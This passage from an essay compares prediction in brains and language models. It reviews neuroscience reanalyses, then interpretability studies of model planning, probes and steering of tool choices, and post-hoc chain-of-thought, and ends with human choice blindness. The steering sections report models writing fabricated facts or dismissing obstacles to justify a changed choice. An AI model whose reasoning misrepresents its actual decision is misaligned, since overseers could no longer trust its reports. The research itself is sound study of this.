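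A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose some feature of each word, such as how concrete it is, has a correlation of $\rho$ with the same feature of the next word. The brain signal has a correlation of $r$ with the feature of the word the person is hearing, and contains nothing else about the next word. The correlation between the signal and the next word's feature is then

$$\rho\,r$$

With $r=0.1$ and $\rho=0.24$, the signal is $r\rho=0.024$. If neighbouring words are more closely related in predictable passages, so that $\rho=0.28$, it rises to 0.028. The signal appears early and is 17% stronger for predictable words, although this brain represents only the current word.

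The real effects are about this small. Schönmann and colleagues repeated Goldstein's analysis with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond timing. Three people had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. Both of Goldstein's findings held for all three, and the fit before a word began was 17%, 25% and 46% better for predictable words. But the differences in correlation were only 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.024 for the less predictable words. A correlation that size accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in a noisy signal. Replacing the real embeddings with random lists of numbers, one for each word, also worked well, even though these lists contain no information beyond the word's identity.

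The researchers then ran the same analysis on what they call passive control systems, which contain the story but can't predict it. First they replaced the brain signal with the embeddings of the earlier words. They used GloVe embeddings and random lists for the test, and included GPT-2 embeddings for comparison, since GPT-2 does predict. Then they replaced the brain signal with the sound of the recording, measured as its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. They also tested a second MEG dataset, in which 27 people heard computer-generated speech.

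| What the next word's embedding had to reconstruct | Succeeds before the word begins | Better for predictable words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain activity, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| GloVe embeddings of earlier words | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier sound, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Brain activity, computer speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Earlier sound, computer speech | Yes | No |

A sound recording can't expect anything, so neither finding is by itself evidence of expectation. The results for computer-generated speech strengthen the argument, because the advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound and not reliable in the brain activity. Schönmann and colleagues acknowledge that the second dataset also had less than a tenth as much data per person, which could explain the weak brain result.

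### Why the corrections fail

Goldstein's team anticipated part of this problem. In one check, they used random lists and removed every repeated pair of neighbouring words, such as later occurrences of "Sherlock Holmes". The early signal remained, which seemed to rule out learned pairings. But it also remained when Schönmann and colleagues applied the same check to the sound recording.

A more thorough correction, residualisation, subtracts from each embedding whatever a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding. In "You know my methods", it removes from "know" the part that "You" predicts, and so on. In the simplified case, the corrected feature is

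$$e_t=x_t-\rho\,x_{t-1}$$

which has no correlation with $x_{t-1}$. As expected, the corrected embeddings could no longer reconstruct earlier embeddings. They could still reconstruct the earlier sound, and in natural speech they did so better before predictable words.

The correction fails because a brain or a sound recording contains more information about the earlier word than that word's embedding does. After residualisation, the embedding of "Holmes" still identifies the word, and "Holmes" tends to follow the sound of "Sherlock", so the regression can relearn that relationship. Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem when they applied both corrections to the podcast from Goldstein's experiment. They argue that decoders, which instead predict the coming word from brain activity, have this weakness too.

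One journal reviewer asked how relying on links between words differs from prediction, given that people learn statistical patterns too. Schönmann and colleagues answered that a spectrogram of a story contains those links without generating any expectation. The predictions may come from the regression rather than the brain. Another reviewer asked whether some early activation remains once these links are accounted for, and the researchers replied that this method cannot establish whether it does.

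They propose that early brain signals should count as evidence of prediction only if they exceed what a passive control produces, and their MEG signals did not meet this test. The test is sensible for a claim that the brain predicts, but failing it is weak evidence that the brain does not. Noise in a brain recording lowers every correlation with it, while a sound file has almost no noise, so a brain that did predict could still score below the control.

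The same problem arises outside language. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* reanalysed an experiment in which a decoder seemed to detect tones before they sounded. The most likely next tone was physically similar to the previous one, and this similarity alone could explain the result.

### Whether the early signal resembles the word

*Reassessing prediction in the brain*, an *eLife* preprint that has had a first round of review, tests the early signal differently, using the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the ECoG data from Goldstein's experiment. If the brain activates "Holmes" in advance, an encoding model fitted to its response 300 milliseconds after "Holmes" begins should also predict the activity before the word. It did so only within about the last 400 milliseconds before the word, although the early signal went back a second. The researchers then removed from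 the earlier activity everything it shared with the later activity. This should have erased any advance copy of the response, but most of the early signal remained.

A reviewer objected that the brain might represent an expected word in a more abstract form, or as a set of probabilities, and convert it when the word arrives. The researchers agreed that this test rules out only predictions that take the same form as the word's later representation, but pointed to another test that works whatever form the prediction takes. They added the next word's embedding to the current word's, as Caucheteux's team had done. The fit did not improve until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. By then the next word had usually started, since words began 230 to 240 milliseconds apart.

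GPT-2's embedding of the current word already contains much of GPT-2's prediction of the next word, so adding the next word might have made little difference even if the brain does predict. But the result was the same with GloVe, which does not predict the next word. A more serious weakness, which another reviewer criticised, is that the preprint relies on finding no effect but reports no significance tests or estimates of noise.

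The fMRI result could still be real. Each scan took about 1.5 seconds and covered several words, whose embeddings Caucheteux's team averaged. The preprint suggests that the team's method may have detected an expectation about the general meaning of what was coming instead of particular words, which would be prediction but not next-token prediction.

The researchers under criticism don't seem to have published a direct reply. In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, who worked on the 2022 study, answers a different complaint, that some studies test their regressions on moments right next to those used for fitting. He points out that his group used separate, continuous stretches of the story. This is good practice, but neighbouring words are still correlated within each stretch, as "Sherlock" and "Holmes" are. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026), by Nastase,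 Zada and colleagues including Hasson, argues that language models handle the context-dependence of natural language in a way that rule-based systems could not, a claim that doesn't depend on the early signal.

### Older evidence for prediction

Schönmann and colleagues think a large body of other work supports the view that people predict language, most of which measures what happens after a word arrives. People read surprising words more slowly, and surprisal is a robust predictor of both behaviour and brain activity, according to *What's Surprising About Surprisal*. The best-known brain response is the N400, a change in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, which is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* reports that language models' surprisal accounts for many N400 results but overestimates or underestimates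 the response in other cases, including some grammatical errors.

These responses are ambiguous because "cream" may be easy to process after "coffee with" either because the brain prepared it in advance or because it fits easily into the sentence once it arrives. Psycholinguists first used surprisal to measure how hard a word is to fit into its sentence. *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain's Response to Single Words* found that surprisal also predicted MEG signals when the words of a sentence were scrambled, which gives a reader much less to predict from. The responses therefore establish that the brain is sensitive to a word's probability, but they are weaker evidence that it prepared the word in advance.

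Researchers can test for preparation in English because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Someone who expects to read that a boy is flying "a kite" should react to "an" before seeing any noun. An influential 2005 study reported such a reaction. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories. They confirmed the reaction to unexpected nouns but not the reaction to articles. If readers do prepare the sound of a coming word, their reaction to the article before it is small.

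Better evidence of preparation comes from sentences written to avoid the problem of related neighbouring words. *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* describes 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. The two sentences in a pair led up to the same final word, such as "baby", but almost never shared content words. Distinct patterns of MEG activity appeared about 100 milliseconds after the final word became predictable and before readers saw it. A leftover response to a shared earlier word can't explain this. The sentences in a pair may still have shared a topic, since a crib suggests babies even to a reader who isn't guessing the next word. Sentences with one obvious ending may also encourage guessing. The experiment shows that the brain can prepare for a specific word, but not that it always does.

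A study by researchers at New York University, Zhejiang University and an institute in Frankfurt suggests that prediction also depends on grammar. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, an earlier conference abstract by Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), appears to describe the same work. In three MEG experiments, the researchers measured how strongly the brain responded to the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning. The response was stronger when the morpheme continued a phrase than when it began a new one, and the difference depended on how certain the phrase boundary was. ECoG recordings of people listening to English stories showed the same pattern.

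ESI (2026), the Frankfurt institute, announced the finding in April 2026 with the claim that the brain "is not a 'next-word-prediction' machine". It explained that working memory is limited, so the brain groups words into phrases, which reduces effort but loses some accuracy. The finding is narrower than the institute's claim. Log loss counts a bit of surprise equally wherever it occurs in a sentence, while the brain's response apparently varies with position. But the study measures prediction by the brain's response to surprisal, so it is evidence about how the brain predicts rather than evidence that it doesn't.

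### Barenholtz: people speak token by token

Elan Barenholtz holds that human language is itself autoregressive, meaning that people produce each word from the words before it. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone writes a program that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left, without knowing what any symbol means. He argues that language models have done the same for human language by learning only how words relate to one another. He adds that people begin sentences without knowing how they will end, and go back when the grammar doesn't work out.

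He mainly infers that if next-token generation is enough to produce language, it would be strange for people to use some other mechanism. The chain rule of probability undermines this inference. It implies that a token-by-token predictor can match even the coin-tossing writer, so the match is no evidence about how people produce their words. Language models do show that a network can learn the patterns of language from a finite amount of text, which the chain rule doesn't guarantee. But this doesn't establish how the text was produced.

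If Barenholtz is right about people, the words so far are the main influence on the next one, along with whatever the speaker sees, feels and remembers, and a separate plan for the whole sentence has little or no effect. Most of the brain recordings can't test this, because they come from people who were listening or reading. Someone might predict other people's words continually and still plan their own sentences in advance.

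Slips of the tongue are more relevant. A person who means to say "a reading list" sometimes says "a leading list", so they must have prepared the beginning of "list" before reaching that word. This rules out the idea that speakers prepare only one word at a time, but they could still produce words autoregressively while preparing later ones in their internal state.

Phillip Hart, a reader who commented on the essay, also objected that children don't learn language from the relations between words alone. He argued that they first connect words such as "mummy" with people and things, and then notice how those words combine. Barenholtz could reply that how a system learned doesn't determine how it works now, but then he could no longer infer that brains and language models share a mechanism from similarities in how they learn. Even if he is right about speech, it wouldn't follow that all human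 thought is autoregressive, because the brain regions used for language are largely separate from those used for reasoning.

### Alexander: training is not thinking

Scott Alexander's claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require people to speak in tokens. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that "next-token predictor" describes the process that shaped a language model, not what happens inside it when it works on a problem. Evolution similarly shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

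His example from inside a model involves literal next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by what amounts to rotating the curve. Training for prediction produced this method, but nobody could have worked it out from the training objective.

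This part of Alexander's argument requires only the premise that a training objective doesn't determine the method a system ends up using. The planetary experiments support this premise, since networks trained to predict positions could fit ellipses or represent forces. So the fact that a model was trained only to predict tokens doesn't show whether it reasons. A tiny network that has learned little more than which words go together was also trained to predict the next token, and its internal workings are nothing like a mathematician's.

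His parallel with people also assumes that brains learn mainly by predicting sensation. He suggests that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he admits this is a simplification. Children also give answers, find out whether they are right and care about the result, which is closer to reinforcement learning. The dispute over early brain signals doesn't settle this either way. A brain could learn from its errors after each word without activating the next word in a form that MEG can detect.

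### Predicting and choosing

Even a perfect predictor of sensation would need something more in order to act. A prediction gives the probability of each outcome, while a choice also depends on how much the outcomes matter. In decision theory, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

$P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's value to the agent. Suppose two people hear the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain, and each would lose 1 unit of value to the annoyance of carrying an umbrella. If one would lose 5 units by getting wet, their expected loss without an umbrella is 1.5, so they should take one. If the other would lose only 2 units, their expected loss is 0.6, so they should leave the umbrella at home. They should act differently only because their $U$ differs, since their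 predictions are identical. Hutter had to add a rule for choosing actions to Solomonoff's ideal predictor because predictions alone don't determine which action to choose.

Some supporters of predictive processing deny that the two are so separate. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and then raises the arm to make the prediction come true. But an animal whose brain aimed only for accurate predictions could stay in a dark, quiet room, so the theory has to include expectations of being fed, warm and safe, which play the same role as $U$.

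A pretrained language model has no separate $U$. It acts by imitating what a writer would probably do, and any goals in its output come from the text it is continuing. After reinforcement learning, a probability of 0.9 for a token is the model's own tendency to produce that token, and no longer a forecast of how often a human writer would use it.

The listening experiments therefore can't answer the brain-scan objection, because they study how people anticipate someone else's words, while the button experiments study how people choose. A brain could learn language by prediction and still select its actions in some other way. Early activity before a button press is compatible with a brain that learns by prediction and with one that learns differently.

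## Reading a language model's choice before it is written

A language model outputs one token at a time, but at each step it can also compute information about later tokens. The argument that brains commit to choices in advance, while token predictors don't, holds only if nothing inside the model determines a later word before the model reaches it. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in people, because they can change some of the numbers inside a model and run it again from the same point.

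### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By default the model's second line ended in "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a word or an idea. When the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".

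The model therefore came up with possible endings first, then wrote towards one of them. Next-token training can reward this, even though the loss is calculated one token at a time. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind is more likely to write "starving" earlier in the line, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will better predict the words leading up to it.

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test for planning that would work on any model and task. If $\mathbf h$ is the model's activity at some token and $\mathbf d$ is the direction of a feature, they suppress the feature by computing

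$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\,\mathbf d$$

and letting the model continue, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They count the feature as planning for a later word if it promotes that word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way, and removes the later word from the output. If suppressing the feature matters only when the word is about to appear, they call this improvisation.

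Gemma 2 2B, a much-studied small model from Google, improvised its rhyme for the same couplet. Its line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", rhymes well enough, but no feature met the conditions for planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. They combined with others that responded to the sound of the rhyme and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". A reader could not tell from the two poems which model had planned its rhyme.

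The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. Of 60 tasks, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36.

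The researchers also tested the base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If the two groups were equally hard, all six failures would fall in the planned group only about 1% of the time, but tasks that call for a plan may be harder. The base model also planned in many of the planned tasks, sometimes badly. On one task, it had features for both the right continuation and a wrong one, and it produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong continuation. Pretraining alone can therefore produce some planning, which later training seems to refine.

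The definition probably includes some features that are not plans. In one task, the feature that promoted a later "2" was active at the word "find" in the question, more than 160 tokens before the formula began. That feature could just as easily be part of how the model represents the question. Some features also promoted mostly unrelated words. The rhyme is a more convincing example of planning, because suppressing one word produced a sensible line built around another.

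### Reading a tool choice before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the brain-scan experiments. They used probes to predict tool calls from a reasoning model's activity after it had read a request but before it had written any reasoning. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, each on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Only some of the requests suit the available tools.

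The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes' scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer in each model.

The probes' early readings agreed with their readings at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late readings matched the models' actual choices almost perfectly. If both choices were equally common and errors were equally likely in either direction, 80% agreement would give about 0.28 bits of information about the choice, out of a possible one bit. That is roughly ten times as much as the scans gave in the 2008 button experiment, and it comes from single cases instead of averages over a run.

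The button presses were arbitrary choices, however, while a request largely determines whether a tool would help. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the model will probably not call it. A high score might therefore show only that the model has understood the request, and a classifier that saw only the words of the request might also do well. The button experiments had a similar problem because people tended to switch sides.

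The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty as a way of checking the choice. Part of the drop could instead come from differences in the text between examples. Before the reasoning starts, the model is at the same point in every example, but 5% of the way in, it is in the middle of a different sentence each time, which makes the choice harder to detect.

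### Steering the choice

To find out whether the early activity influences the choice, the researchers averaged it over examples that ended in a tool call and over examples that did not. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $\mathbf v$, which they added to the model's activity or subtracted from it:

$$\mathbf v=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{tool}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{no tool}},\qquad \mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v$$

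Adding $\mathbf v$ should make the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it should make a call less likely. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 examples in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Changed from tool to no tool | Changed from no tool to tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
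| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

The experiment shows that this direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began. The researchers took $\mathbf v$ from the activity before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the request and at every token it wrote. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off, steering changed only 18% to 29% of choices, in every case fewer than with reasoning on. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, steering should have worked about as well without it. The reasoning seems to have contributed to the effect, though it also gave the steering many more tokens to act on.

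After steering, the model's written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it also wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but then wrote that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

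Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how steering had changed the reasoning. Where they agreed, the steered model had invented facts or dismissed an obstacle in 156 of the 161 cases in which it switched to calling a tool, but in 4 of the 88 cases in which it switched to not calling one. When it switched to not calling a tool, its reasoning more often showed long hesitation or a reversal partway through. For example, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model repeatedly questioned whether it also needed the state and eventually abandoned the search. The model apparently needs to invent less to justify not acting, because it can nearly always find some detail that the user left out.

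### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers instead of tool choices. They gave five instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions of four types and recorded activity at the last token before the reasoning. The results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B, show when an answer is readable that early:

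| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. It scored only 0.69 to 0.78 on that task in the other four models. A model can recognise an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism before it starts to explain, but it works out the order of three books on a shelf partly in the text it writes.

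Contrary reasoning could still change a model's early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models kept their answer at least 80% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, without needing to write anything first. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions.

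Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally strong steering in a random direction. Some of the resulting explanations contained falsehoods that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. However, a language model used as a judge found both faults in 108 of 200 sampled changed answers, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning in general. Steering also acted on the tokens in which the model gave its final answer, so it may sometimes have changed the answer directly.

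Cox and colleagues had little success with GPT-OSS 20B, the only model they tested that was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Their probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering hardly changed any answers, even on that task. They suspect that such models rely more on what they write. However, GPT-OSS 20B sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiment because they thought this design needed a different method. Steering may therefore have failed because the method didn't suit the model's design.

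Another way to find out when an answer settles is to interrupt the model. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They compared these answers with the one the model gave before any reasoning. Across five models, one of them at two levels of effort, the share of cases in which the answer never changed depended heavily on the task:

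| Task | Answer never changed |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 50–68% |
| Solving a mathematics problem with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

The paper's title fits the first row much better than the last. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the kind of choice that settles earliest, so their results provide little evidence about how a model solves an equation.

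Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B produced an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning after it last changed its answer. They regard most of this as explanation after the decision, and a probe that stopped the reasoning early could cut about 500 tokens while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. But nobody can tell which change is the last until the reasoning ends. The later reasoning may also be a useful check, just as a person who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total has more reason to trust it.

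### A decision that forms on the way

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a case in which the choice between acting and not acting does form during the reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and had to decide whether to speak, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They included a classifier that sees only the text of the conversation, which is the control that the tool experiment needs.

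Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. The text-only classifier reached 0.631, so the model's activity contained little information about the decision beyond what the conversation already provided. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Part of that rise may come from the text of the reasoning, which is by then in the model's input and may nearly state the decision.

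The team then trained the same model, from the same starting parameters and on the same task, to give its decision without reasoning first. A probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This version reached its decision before it could write anything, whereas the earlier version reached its decision while writing.

This comparison suggests why the tasks differ. The original model could not make the decision without reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, it interrupted at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Once it had learned to decide directly, the decision appeared early. Across these studies, a choice tends to be readable before the reasoning when the model can make it without writing anything down, and forms later when the model needs the intermediate steps. This evidence comes mostly from comparing tasks, so other differences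 between them could contribute.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The filler pushed the model back towards its habit of interrupting. Compared with the filler baseline, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. The content had a modest influence, which a test without the filler would have overstated.

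### The next word or the final answer

A probe used in the middle of the reasoning can also mislead by detecting a name the model is about to mention rather than the answer it has reached. Suppose a model is working out which of five people has a key, and it writes that Ben is a possibility before settling on Clara. Just before it writes "Ben", its internal activity has to contain whatever is needed to produce that name. A researcher whose probe detects "Ben" at that point could wrongly conclude that the model had chosen Ben as its answer and later switched to Clara.

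Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two probes on the same activity, one to identify the option the model was about to mention and the other to identify its final answer. They used artificial puzzles whose wording gave no clue to the answer, and recorded activity just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one.

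| Model | Next option mentioned | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

In Qwen, the probes could identify the coming word almost every time but did barely better than chance on the final answer, which became readable only as the model approached it. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

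A probe may fail because it is too weak, so the researchers tested theirs by adding an artificial trace of the correct answer to the model's activity. The probe detected this trace even at a tenth of its full strength. This makes a strong answer signal of that form unlikely, but the model might represent its answer in a form this probe would miss.

In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the model's activity just before it named one option with activity from just before it named another. The next name changed to the other option in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The option the model was about to mention seems to have had little to do with its final answer. The researchers treat this result cautiously because a separate attempt to steer the final answer failed in all 400 cases.

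The order reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat the best constant guess by 23 percentage points, while the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. The second probe worked well even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%, so it was detecting the model's choice, not the difficulty or the facts of the question.

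Han and colleagues do not know what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the design of the probe all changed together. They tried to vary these separately, but their probes for the next option did not train reliably on the puzzles. The reversal fits the pattern in the other studies. A model may recall the answer to a knowledge question immediately, whereas Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles without written reasoning. But a simpler probe used before the reasoning could not predict the answers to MMLU questions either (26.6% correct, with chance at 25%), so the results also depend on the probe.

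This confound is a serious problem for claims about when a model reaches its choice during its reasoning. It matters less for the early readings of Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues, because a model that has not started to reason is not about to name its choice. It applies more to their near-perfect readings at the end of the reasoning, because the decision follows almost immediately.

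Experiments that damage the written reasoning have a related weakness, because the model may copy an answer stated in the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Introducing errors into the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points if Garcia removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. While models were writing their own solutions, Garcia's probes detected early commitment to an answer in fewer than 5% of cases, which agrees with the low figures for numeric answers in the interruption experiment. Cox and colleagues avoided the copying problem by never stating the conclusion in their misleading reasoning.

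### What the two kinds of recording can show

These experiments show that a system can write strictly one token at a time and still have a rhyme or a tool choice largely in place beforehand. Early signs of a choice in a person's brain therefore don't show that the person works differently from a token predictor. They don't show that the two work alike either, because many kinds of system could prepare a choice before expressing it.

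The evidence from models is much stronger than the evidence from brains. Researchers can read a model's activity exactly on a single trial, then repeat the trial with one change and compare the results. In the fMRI studies of choice, researchers averaged a slow signal over trials and observed the early activity without changing it to see whether the choice would change too. Even with complete access to models, researchers have not settled what the signals in them mean. Some probes meant to detect a decision have detected the coming word instead, and steering has sometimes damaged the reasoning it was supposed to redirect.

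Another difference is that most of the model experiments used questions with better and worse answers, while the button experiments used arbitrary choices. The rhyme comes closest to an arbitrary choice, since either "rabbit" or "habit" would do. If a researcher asked a model to name left or right at random, and the model gave each a probability of one half, the program that draws the token would settle the choice using a random number from outside the network. Before that draw, no probe could predict the result better than chance, even with a complete recording of the network. If the model wrote some reasoning first, earlier draws might make one answer more likely, and a probe could detect that. Researchers know exactly where randomness enters a model's choice, but they dispute whether it enters the brain's choice through early draws or late noise.

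Models also have no counterpart to the time at which people report having decided. Researchers instead time a model's early activity relative to when the model starts to reason or writes its choice. Writing the choice is more like pressing the button than noticing an intention to press it. Activity before the first reasoning token therefore doesn't count as activity before the model was aware, and none of these results depends on whether a model is aware of anything.

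Distinguishing reportable from unreportable processing avoids the question of timing. A July 2026 paper on "J-space" and a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are relevant to this distinction. The steering experiments are a simple example of this distinction, because the added direction changed what the model did, but the published explanations mention volume controls and city names instead. A researcher could ask the model when it had decided, but the reply would be more generated text, and the researcher would need an independent reason to trust it.

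## Whether learning from words misses unconscious thought

People's accounts of their own decisions need independent checking too. If those accounts are unreliable, a model that learns from them may learn the wrong thing. This worry underlies the version of the brain-scan objection based on words coming too late. That version assumes that choices take shape before people are aware of them, that text contains only what reached the writer's awareness, and that a model learns only what the text contains.

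The button experiments are weak evidence that choices form before awareness, since an early bias could also explain the results. But psychologists have other evidence, from more ordinary situations, that people often don't know what shaped their choices.

### People who explain their choices wrongly

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

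In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, in the detergent test) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. After reading a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, 86% of students said that a description of the baby's messy crib had added to the passage's emotional impact, but students who read a version without it were just as moved.

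Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On their account, people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly cause such choices, much as an onlooker would. The explanation will be right if the real cause is obvious.

The experiments don't fully support this conclusion. Half of the students who answered "Tide" after memorising the word pair would presumably have given that answer anyway, so "my mother uses it" may often have been true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may have been only part of the cause, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The two researchers also mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) call Nisbett and Wilson's review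 of earlier research selective and argue that the pair's own data could reflect cues about what the researchers expected.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could accurately report that the last pair felt softest without knowing that it felt softest because it came last. That may answer the sceptics, but it makes little difference to a model that learns from the shopper's words, which still omit the influence of position.

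Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to check individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure.

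Raters who didn't know which choices were switched found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have described the original choice. Others mistakenly described the original face, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the substituted photo wasn't smiling, so what people say does include some of their real reasons.

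The participants may also have noticed more than they admitted. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a similar experiment on a computer, with colour photographs of various subjects and eight switches per person. The 41 participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, participants identified most of the others, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils had widened at switches they hadn't mentioned, as they do in surprise. Ten participants never mentioned a switch during the experiment, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

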